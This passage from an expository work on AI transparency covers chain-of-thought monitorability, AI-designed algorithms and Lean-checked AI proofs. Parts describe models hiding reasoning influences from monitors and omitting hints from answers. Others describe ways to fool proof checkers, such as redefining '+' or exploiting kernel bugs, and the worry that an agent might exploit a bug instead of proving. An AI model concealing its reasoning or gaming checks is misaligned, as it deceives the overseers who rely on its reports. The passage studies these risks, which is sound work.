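The bank wanted the outcome in the first row, but its scoring favours the one in the third. An auditor who read the reasoning after this training would find no mention of the address and might conclude that the problem was solved, although the forecasts would depend on the address as much as before. The reasoning would have been more useful if the bank had never scored it.

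The outcome depends on what the model can do without writing it down. If a model could use the address only by writing about it, only the first two rows would be possible, and the penalty would work as the bank intended. As models get better at reasoning without writing, the third row becomes possible too, so a penalty that worked on one generation of models could hide the same behaviour in the next.

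Human judges create similar pressure if they reward reasoning for being tidy or confident. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, readers preferred a format in which they caught fewer errors, and a company that trained on such preferences would teach its model to write in that format. Rewarding brevity also does damage, because the model will leave things out.

Even if nobody scores the reasoning, training on results does not reward a model for writing down everything that influenced it. This may explain why the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit hints but hardly ever mentioned them.

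A model also has to be able to adjust its reasoning text separately from its answer. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this when researchers told them what their chains of thought should or should not contain, which it considered good news. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training after pretraining reduced it. By November the company had reported, less reassuringly, that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. The AI Security Institute also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute explicitly told the models to leave content out, so its tests do not measure how often models do so unprompted.

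Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Suppose half of a model's responses are unsafe. Before reading the reasoning, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a response is safe, the same as for a coin toss. If the reasoning lets the reader predict correctly nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

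The method worked on three models whose training had made their reasoning less informative. One was trained to shorten its reasoning, one was trained against a program that checked its reasoning, and one was trained on artificial documents. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that had not been degraded in this way.

But reasoning can predict an output without describing how the model reached it. "I carried the one and got 95" lets a reader predict the answer, so it would score perfectly on mutual information even though Claude didn't carry a one. The method should therefore help people who want a warning of what a model is about to do, but it does less for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

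### Why users see a summary

Several companies hide the raw chain of thought from users and show them a summary, usually written by another model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the raw text as reasons for doing this.

The first reason is that a raw chain of thought can run to thousands of words, with false starts and repetition. The second is that rivals can train their own models on the text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models Jia and Mu tested, is a small model that learned to reason from the output of a much larger one. DeepSeek used its own system's output and published the result, but a competitor with access to another company's raw reasoning could do the same without permission. Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret for a similar commercial reason.

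The third reason concerns training. If customers read the raw text, a company will want to train away rude remarks, half-formed accusations and dangerous details. That puts the reasoning under the same pressure as the bank's penalty for mentioning an address. If only the company's monitors read the text, the company can leave it alone. Hiding the text from the public may therefore keep it closer to the model's actual reasoning, but the public then has to rely on the company to read it.

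Users who see only the final answer can miss much of the reasoning. Young searched for words referring to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same experiment, reports a mismatch between reasoning and answer in 55.4% of cases where a hint had succeeded. The rate was below 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B. The difference between models suggests companies have some control over how much of the reasoning reaches the user.

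A summary could preserve more than these answers did. If the summarising model were told to report anything outside the question that affected the answer, a user might learn about the professor, but a model told to be brief and reassuring would probably leave the professor out. Users cannot tell which kind of summary they are getting unless someone with access to the raw text checks the summary against it.

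## Algorithms designed by AI: bin packing, 3SUM and minimum spanning trees

People can read and run an algorithm written by a language model, and sometimes prove things about it, regardless of what went on inside the model. By contrast, when a model recommends refusing a mortgage, its written reasoning may be the only account of the decision that anyone can read.

An automated designer is an AI system that produces algorithms, programs or proofs for people to use. When people use one, a machine does most of the development as well as the computation. It may discard thousands of attempts before producing a program that fits on a page.

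### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and later built a successor, AlphaEvolve. Both search for programs that do well at a task the user has chosen. The user supplies a starting program, which can be useless, and an evaluator, a separate program that scores every candidate. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, describe FunSearch as a loop:

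1. Start with a large number of programs, which may all be copies of one simple program.
2. Run them all, discard those whose output has the wrong form, and keep the few with the highest scores.
3. Show some of these to a language model and ask it to write many programs that resemble them.
4. Run the new programs, and repeat.

The evaluator never changes during a run. The language model's changes to a program are kept or discarded based only on the score, whether the idea behind them was good, bad or absent.

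Useless code therefore also survives if it doesn't lower the score. In one of Ellenberg and colleagues' runs, the evaluator expected two lists of numbers, but a successful program returned three. The evaluator ignored the third, so the search didn't select against the code that produced it. Anyone who reads an evolved program has to work out which parts matter.

### An evolved rule for packing bins

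Bin packing means fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. A standard rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Suppose the bins hold 10, and items of size 5, 3, 5 and 7 arrive in that order.

| Item | What Best Fit does | Room left in that bin |
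|---|---|---|
| 5 | Opens bin 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Adds it to bin 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Opens bin 2 | 5 |
| 7 | Opens bin 3 | 3 |

Best Fit uses three bins, although two would be enough (5 + 5 and 3 + 7). It needs the third because it puts the 3 in bin 1, leaving a gap of 2 that is too small for any of the items. A rule that avoided such gaps would open a second bin for the 3, and both later items would then fit exactly.

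FunSearch's creators used it to evolve packing rules for particular mixes of items. In one mix, the sizes are whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100, and the bins hold 150. The best rule, c12, scores each bin by the room left after adding the item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest one in a tie.

| Room left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
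| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even an item of 100 leaves 50 units of space. So the rule never chooses a bin that would be left with 8 to 21 units. It only accepts a very tight fit or a roomy one, and five of the eleven branches in the code could be deleted without changing any decision.

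Suppose an item of 40 arrives, and the open bins have room for 55 and 100. Best Fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15 that no later item can fill because the smallest item is 20. c12 puts it in the second bin, which then has room for 60.

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) measured the gain on 1,000 sets of 500 items. c12 beat Best Fit by 2.0% on average. Since 500 such items fill at least 200 bins, this saves about four bins per set. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than Best Fit.

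### Readable code that experts did not understand

The article that introduced FunSearch states that "FunSearch outputs programs that tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez, specialists in scheduling, tested this claim using a definition from earlier research, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They asked whether someone who looked at the code for a packing rule could have predicted that it would beat Best Fit.

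c12 did fairly well on this test. Its behaviour follows from the scores, and FunSearch's creators had already noticed its preference for very tight fits. But they evolved another rule, c14, for a mix in which sizes cluster around 40 and only about one item in twelve is smaller than 20. Bins in this mix hold 100. c14 begins by giving each bin the score

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³,

where *s* is the size of the item, *b* is the room in the bin and *c* is the capacity. It then makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so a bin's chance of receiving an item depends partly on how full its neighbour happens to be.

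Anyone with a calculator could follow these steps for a given item, but Herrmann and Pallez couldn't tell from them what the rule would do over thousands of items. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of Worst Fit, which chooses the emptiest bin in use. When both rules put an item in a bin already in use, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin where Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez point out that they would have had to do the same experiments on a program whose code they could not see.

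Written explanations don't necessarily help either. A later system, Evolution of Heuristics, evolves a description in ordinary language alongside each program. According to a comment in the code of its best packing rule, one term is there "to penalize large bins". But the term adds 0.8 to the score of a bin that would have a lot of room left, and only 0.3 to the score of any other bin. The rule picks the bin with the highest score, so the term favours the bins it is supposed to penalise. This is another unfaithful explanation, but here a reader can check the comment against the line of code beside it.

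Herrmann and Pallez's experiments led them to a single explanation for all three rules. When few items are smaller than 20, a gap of less than 20 usually stays empty. It is therefore better to keep a bin open until an item fills it almost completely, provided that enough items are still to come. This also explains why c12 does badly with fewer than 90 items, since the packing ends before many of the bins receive such an item.

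They then wrote a rule with two adjustable numbers. It accepts a fit that leaves at most *a* or at least *b* units of space in the bin, and otherwise opens a new bin. For the first mix of items, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, it beat c12 by 0.71% and Best Fit by 2.71%. For the second, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, it beat c14 by 0.12%. They can find good values for a new mix in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed up to millions of calls to a language model to produce one rule. When they changed the mix of items without evolving the rules again, c14's results in one case were too poor to fit on their chart.

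A person can also predict a failure of the simpler rule without running it. If every item has a size of 20, the rule puts only six in each bin, because a seventh would leave a gap of 10. Best Fit would pack seven, so for 42 items it needs six bins and the simpler rule needs seven. A company could work this out before installing the rule and check whether it ever gets deliveries like that.

FunSearch's creators could answer that this supports them, because they had proposed that the system would suggest programs and researchers would examine them for useful features, which is roughly what happened. Herrmann and Pallez concede that their study fits this description, and that it may have helped to know in advance that a rule better than Best Fit existed. But that knowledge came from the evolved rules' scores, and the explanation of c14 came from experiments that would have worked equally well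 if the program's code had been secret.

So a person can read a program and follow what it does with any given input without understanding why it works or when it will fail. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable in the same way, but nobody could have learned from its curves that its bias would reverse in the pilot.

### A program for hypercubes that worked before anyone knew why

Readable code was more helpful to Ellenberg and colleagues, who used an automated designer on a problem in pure mathematics. They wanted to find large hypercubes in a network of all the orderings of *n* objects, where two orderings are connected if swapping two objects turns one into the other. A square is a hypercube of dimension 2, a cube has dimension 3, and a hypercube of dimension *d* has 2^*d* corners.

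Their evaluator measured a related quantity that is easy to compute and turned out to equal the dimension in the cases they found. By hand, they could reach 2*n* − 4 when *n* is even. FunSearch came close to this within half an hour. They then ran AlphaEvolve overnight, for about $70 in language model calls, and it found a program that reached 32 for 16 objects, compared with 28 by hand, and 80 for 32 objects, compared with 60.

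Williamson (2026), one of the five authors, recalls in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that the team then had a program that performed well, but they did not know why. Williamson says the next stage, "decompiling" the program into something with human meaning, took several days. The program was long, and it contained an optimisation routine that the authors believe almost never ran and a search through many constructions that always ended with the same one.

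The part that did the work, when *n* was a power of 2, was very simple. Number the positions from 0 to 7 and write each number with three binary digits. Then reverse the digits. Position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. Position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. Doing this for all eight positions gives the ordering

0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

This ordering is one corner of the hypercube, and its reverse is the opposite corner. The mathematicians had already found this pair for eight objects, but they didn't notice the pattern in the binary digits until they saw a program that produced it for larger numbers.

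The pattern also let the team describe every other corner. An ordering of eight objects can be drawn as eight marks on a chessboard, one in each row and column. The ordering belongs to the hypercube if every rectangle contains exactly one mark when the board is cut into 2-by-4 rectangles in either direction. Of the 40,320 orderings of eight objects, 4,096 pass this test, which is the number of corners of a 12-dimensional hypercube. The team proved that the same kind of description works for every power of 2, although AlphaEvolve had tested its programs only on values of *n* from 10 to 50.

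Ellenberg and colleagues call the program "highly interpretable", and by the standard of the packing rules it was, since inspecting it led to an explanation and then to a proof. But the inspection took five specialists several days, and they had to ignore most of the code to find the simple idea in it.

Statisticians already use such orderings to spread sample points evenly, so the authors searched the record of the run to find out whether AlphaEvolve had taken the pattern from existing literature. They found no reference to that work. The record did contain earlier programs, not visible in the finished one, that reversed binary digits and got the best known result for powers of 2. Those programs did badly on other values of *n*, and the evaluator averaged over all the values, so the final program did not descend from them, and the run happened to find the idea again.

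The authors realised that a different evaluator would have recognised it the first time. An ordering of 32 objects can always be extended to 33 or more without lowering the score, so the evaluator could have credited each program with its best result for any number up to *n*. This is a practical reason to keep records of an automated designer's development process, because only those records can show that the scoring rule discarded something good.

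FunSearch also produced a larger "cap set" in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line. Anyone can check by computer that the set meets this condition, but Ellenberg and colleagues have found no satisfying explanation of why it is so large, and think there may not be one.

### 3SUM and shortest paths: an improvement too small to measure

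For a packing rule, the evaluator can simply count bins. Some claims about algorithms are beyond the reach of any such test.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, 2, 5, 11 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The classic method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* towns. Decades of research had sped up both methods only slightly, without lowering the exponents 2 and 3. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower them, and used that assumption as evidence that hundreds of other problems were also hard.

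*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved the assumption false. Its algorithms take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for shortest paths when the inputs are whole numbers that aren't extremely large.

The number of steps saved for 3SUM, as a fraction of *n*², is 1 − *n*^−0.0008. With a trillion numbers this is

1 − (10¹²)^−0.0008 = 1 − 10^−0.0096 ≈ 0.022,

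or about 2%. To halve the work, the list would need about 10^376 numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Even these figures overstate the new method's advantage, because they ignore the constant that multiplies the number of steps. If each step of the new method took a thousand times as much work as a step of the old one, the new method would not be faster until *n* was a 1 followed by 3,750 zeros. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the real constants as "enormous". A company that timed both methods on the largest list it could store would find the new one slower, and would be right to keep using the old one.

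A timing test could also favor a method that leaves the assumption intact. Earlier researchers had sped up 3SUM by logarithmic factors. On a trillion numbers, a method that took *n*²/log₂ *n* steps would do about one-fortieth of the work of the textbook method. The new method would overtake it only when *n* had more than 5,000 digits. But the logarithmic speed-up leaves the exponent at 2, and only the new method refutes the assumption. The claim is about how the work grows for every *n*, however large, so it needs a proof.

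### How an AI's proof became a paper that people could follow

An Anthropic employee had been using an internal research version of Claude to investigate open problems in cryptography. The employee asked the model to verify and improve some proposed codes that rely on the difficulty of a problem related to 3SUM. Instead, it produced an algorithm that solves the problem faster than researchers had thought possible.

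The session ran to 16 million tokens without any human input. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, this is 12 million words, which would take about 800 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody has to read it to check the result, because the proof doesn't depend on how Claude found it.

Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement and with an offer of payment. They then worked to understand it, simplify it and extend it. Their explanation of the main idea goes roughly as follows:

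- Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into a question about networks: for certain pairs of points, do the two points have a neighbour in common?
- Answering this for chosen pairs is the same as multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices) and reading off chosen entries of the result.
- Fast methods for multiplying matrices split the work into a tree of smaller and smaller multiplications, and compute every entry whether or not anyone wants it.
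- The new algorithm skips the branches of the tree that contribute only to unwanted entries.

Skipping branches saves little in most fast methods, because the wanted entries depend on nearly all of them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the approach with other methods and failed. The approach works with a formula that the mathematician Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, because many entries in that formula share the same branches. A reader can learn what the new idea is and why nobody had made it work before from this explanation, but not from the exponent 1.9992.

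The two authors sometimes chose clarity over performance. They replaced part of Claude's argument with other people's published results, which made the connection to earlier research clearer. They avoided specialised language in the central section so that non-experts could follow it. They also found slightly faster algorithms with Claude's help but left them out because they were much more complicated. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month and simplified the work further.

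After the paper was written, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. People already understood the argument by then, so the check gave them a second reason to believe the results.

### Minimum spanning trees: the time limit that nobody knew

Suppose an engineer wants to connect four towns by cable. The possible links are A–B for 1 million euros, B–C for 2 million, A–C for 3 million, C–D for 4 million and B–D for 5 million. The cheapest network that connects all four towns, called the minimum spanning tree, is A–B, B–C and C–D, for 7 million.

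People have long known simple rules for finding such trees. One, which Princeton University's *Notes on Minimum Spanning Trees* (2009) call the red rule, is to look for a loop and reject its most expensive link. A–B, B–C and A–C form a loop, so we reject A–C. B–C, C–D and B–D form another, so we reject B–D. The remaining links form the minimum spanning tree.

The open question was how fast a minimum spanning tree algorithm could be. Any method has to look at every link, so with *m* links it needs at least about *m* steps. The best possible running time is therefore linear, or proportional to *m*. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached linear time in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices. The fastest known method without random choices, published by Bernard Chazelle in 2000, takes about *m* steps multiplied by a function that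 grows with the size of the network. That function grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, so no timing test could have distinguished the method's running time from linear time.

In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) gave a deterministic algorithm and proved that no other could beat it by more than a constant factor. They showed that its running time matches the smallest number of comparisons between edge weights that any such algorithm needs, but nobody knew that number. People could therefore read the algorithm, run it and prove it optimal without knowing whether it took linear time.

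*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) settled the question by giving a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. If this algorithm uses the costs only by comparing them with each other, as the 1999 algorithm does, then the 1999 algorithm also takes linear time.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The authors say their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. Astra's chain of thought might not show how it arrived at them, but a mathematician can still check whether the algorithm is correct by studying the proof.

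Anyone can check a proposed tree without knowing how an algorithm found it. Adding any rejected link to the tree creates a loop, and the tree is the cheapest possible if each rejected link is at least as expensive as every other link in its loop. An engineer could therefore use an algorithm that nobody understood and check every network it proposed. Those checks would show that each answer was right, but not that the algorithm would finish in linear time on the next network.

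### What each kind of evidence lets a person check

| Evidence | What a person can check with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | What the program does with a given input, and which facts it uses | Whether it beats other programs, and why |
| Measured performance | How well it did on the inputs people tried | How it does on different inputs, or on larger ones than a computer can handle |
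| Proof | That a precise statement holds for every input it covers | Whether the statement matters in practice, and often what the main idea was |
| Human explanation | When the method should work, and how to adapt it | Whether the explanation is true |

Which of these is most useful depends on what someone wants to do. A warehouse operator who packs similar parcels every day could rely on c12's measured performance, as a reliabilist would, as long as they kept measuring it. If they expected the parcels to change, Herrmann and Pallez's explanation would be more useful, because it indicates when the advantage should disappear. Neither would help with 3SUM, where the improvement makes no noticeable difference in practice and the result matters because of what it proves.

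An explanation also has to be checked, because it can sound reasonable and still be wrong, as the comment about large bins was. Herrmann and Pallez tested their account by varying the number of items and the range of sizes, and Ellenberg and colleagues confirmed theirs with a proof.

A proof can be very hard to learn from. Williamson gives the example of a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof about whole numbers, and expects AI systems to produce more proofs without understanding. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper is evidence that people can recover the understanding afterwards, at least when the proof contains an idea that a specialist can recognise. Recovering it is worthwhile because the authors know which steps of their argument lose some of the savings and can tell other researchers where to look for a better exponent.

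More algorithms now come with proofs that a computer has checked. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the new spanning-tree result, comes with Lean files for its own shortest-path results. Beginners are learning to do this too. In Brown University's programming assignment *Return to Moravia* (2026), students take a spanning-tree program they wrote earlier, have Claude translate it into Lean, and prove properties of it.

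For the assignment, students must ask for a translation so literal that they can recognise their own code in it, and must avoid Lean's large mathematical library, which would make the translation harder for them to understand. Lean cannot check that the translation is still the same program, so a proof about the Lean version is of little use to a student who can't tell.

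## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computers before people understood it

Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood and rewrote Claude's argument about 3SUM before Anthropic verified it in Lean. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean check came first, and mathematicians are still working out why the proof works.

### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except 1 and themselves. Nobody knows a simple formula for the next prime, but mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes there are up to any number *x*. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. It implies that once *x* passes a few thousand, the error is always less than

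√*x* × ln *x* / 8π,

which for a million is about 550. For very large numbers, this means that roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are correct.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would make the error in the prime count grow roughly like *x*^0.9 instead of *x*^0.5.

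### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that no paper came with the proof. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which deals with questions such as how evenly the primes are divided among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

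*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. By Alpöge's account, he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

According to the note, only code was released because a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge called that number a joke three days later. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge guessed that most were unnecessary. Specialists could not follow the note's short outline either. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the outline read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth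 taking seriously.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from axioms or earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines that mathematicians maintain together. Someone relying on a Lean proof therefore has to trust the statement and the checking software, but not the author.

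A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before the release. Buzzard wrote them for anyone faced with a large amount of Lean code, especially if an AI system produced it.

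### Does the formal statement say what is meant?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, even though it is not the intended theorem.

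People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer remembered to exclude zero but also required *n* to be a multiple of 4. Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement and knew the real theorem would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

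The short Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is, in words, that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the list would start at −4, and the statement would wrongly require −2 to have a real part of 1/2. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the statement in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

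Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proves it. That is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because the theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence that none of the definitions is too broad, because an overly broad definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

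### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling a large Lean proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since unfamiliar code could delete his files.

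Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file. A hardware fault is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, since a random fault would not produce identical files on dozens of machines.

Code can compile and display the right theorem while proving something else. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes Lean treat "+" as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which holds because 1 × 0 = 0. The example passed all the standard checks at the time. Someone could use the same method to replace the zeta function with one whose zeros are easy to find.

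A program called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation, a user supplies a "challenge" file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and a "solution" file, which contains the submitted proof. Comparator checks that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge and uses only axioms from a permitted list. Without the list, someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line.

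For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that relies only on Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Bugs in the checker and the programs built to catch them

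Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. One such bug could be enough to prove anything. If a faulty kernel accepted a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number would show that the number equals 0. All numbers would then be equal, so the real part of every zero would be 1/2.

People had found very few bugs of this kind until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs that August. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people also worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a difficult proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless asked to, but thought the bugs themselves needed a response.

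One answer is to use several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A more ambitious answer is to prove that a checker works. With heavy supervision from Breitner, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof about it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that, according to this proof, everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as a true statement about sets. The statement 0 = 1 can't be interpreted that way, so con-leche would have to reject any proof of it.

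This guarantee covers con-leche's method, but a fault in the software that turns its code into a running program could still cause an error. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and prove that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would pass both versions only if two unrelated sets of tools had matching faults.

The guarantee also assumes that set theory is consistent, as ordinary mathematics does. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have to get past con-leche itself and the other checkers.

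The verifiers gave the checkers an exported file of about 62 gigabytes containing only the raw proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. The checker con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes on a large machine, and nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took 28 minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, initially reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and its Rust translation returned no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof.

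Anthropic's models therefore helped write both the proof and one of its checkers, and Sutherland used Claude to run the tests. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean come from other people, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported file and repeat the checks.

### What "checked in Lean" meant for OpenAI's 722 papers

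In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. Many came with Lean code, but when Buzzard wrote about it in November, people had not yet applied the four tests to all of it.

Most of the papers in the release had no Lean code for their main result, though Buzzard's figures do not quite agree. He writes that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, had some Lean code, but later mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40%. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252, or 35% of the release. If the higher count is right and there are no more such cases, the share is just under 40%.

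OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard suspects that it released the papers before finishing some of the Lean proofs. One paper, for example, claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. The fact that a paper "comes with Lean code" therefore doesn't mean that a computer has verified the whole paper. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

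A correct Lean proof can also accompany a written proof that makes a different argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written explanation, much as Claude's answer of 95 for 36 + 59 is correct although Claude did not reach it by carrying the one. This problem did not arise with Alpöge's release because it had no written proof.

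### The cost of reading 17 million lines

Suppose a specialist could read and follow 200 lines of Lean an hour, which is probably generous. Reading 17 million lines would take 85,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 42 years, or an entire career.

A team of 100 could read the proof in five months, but each member would have read only 1% of it, and someone would still have to put the parts together. Even a person who followed every line might not understand the whole, as happened on a much smaller scale with the evolved bin-packing rules.

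So the proof is opaque because of its size, even though Alpöge published all of it and made every step explicit. Publishing more would not make it easier to understand. A record of Claude's reasoning during the search might be useful to historians, but it would give anyone trying to understand the proof more to read.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *After Math* (2026), written about the Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make further progress. Nobody used to be able to construct an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof gives certainty,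 but they call it an answer to a problem and think a solution must also be intelligible.

After Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle check it themselves. On this reasoning, someone who cannot read 17 million lines and accepts a program's verdict is relying on testimony.

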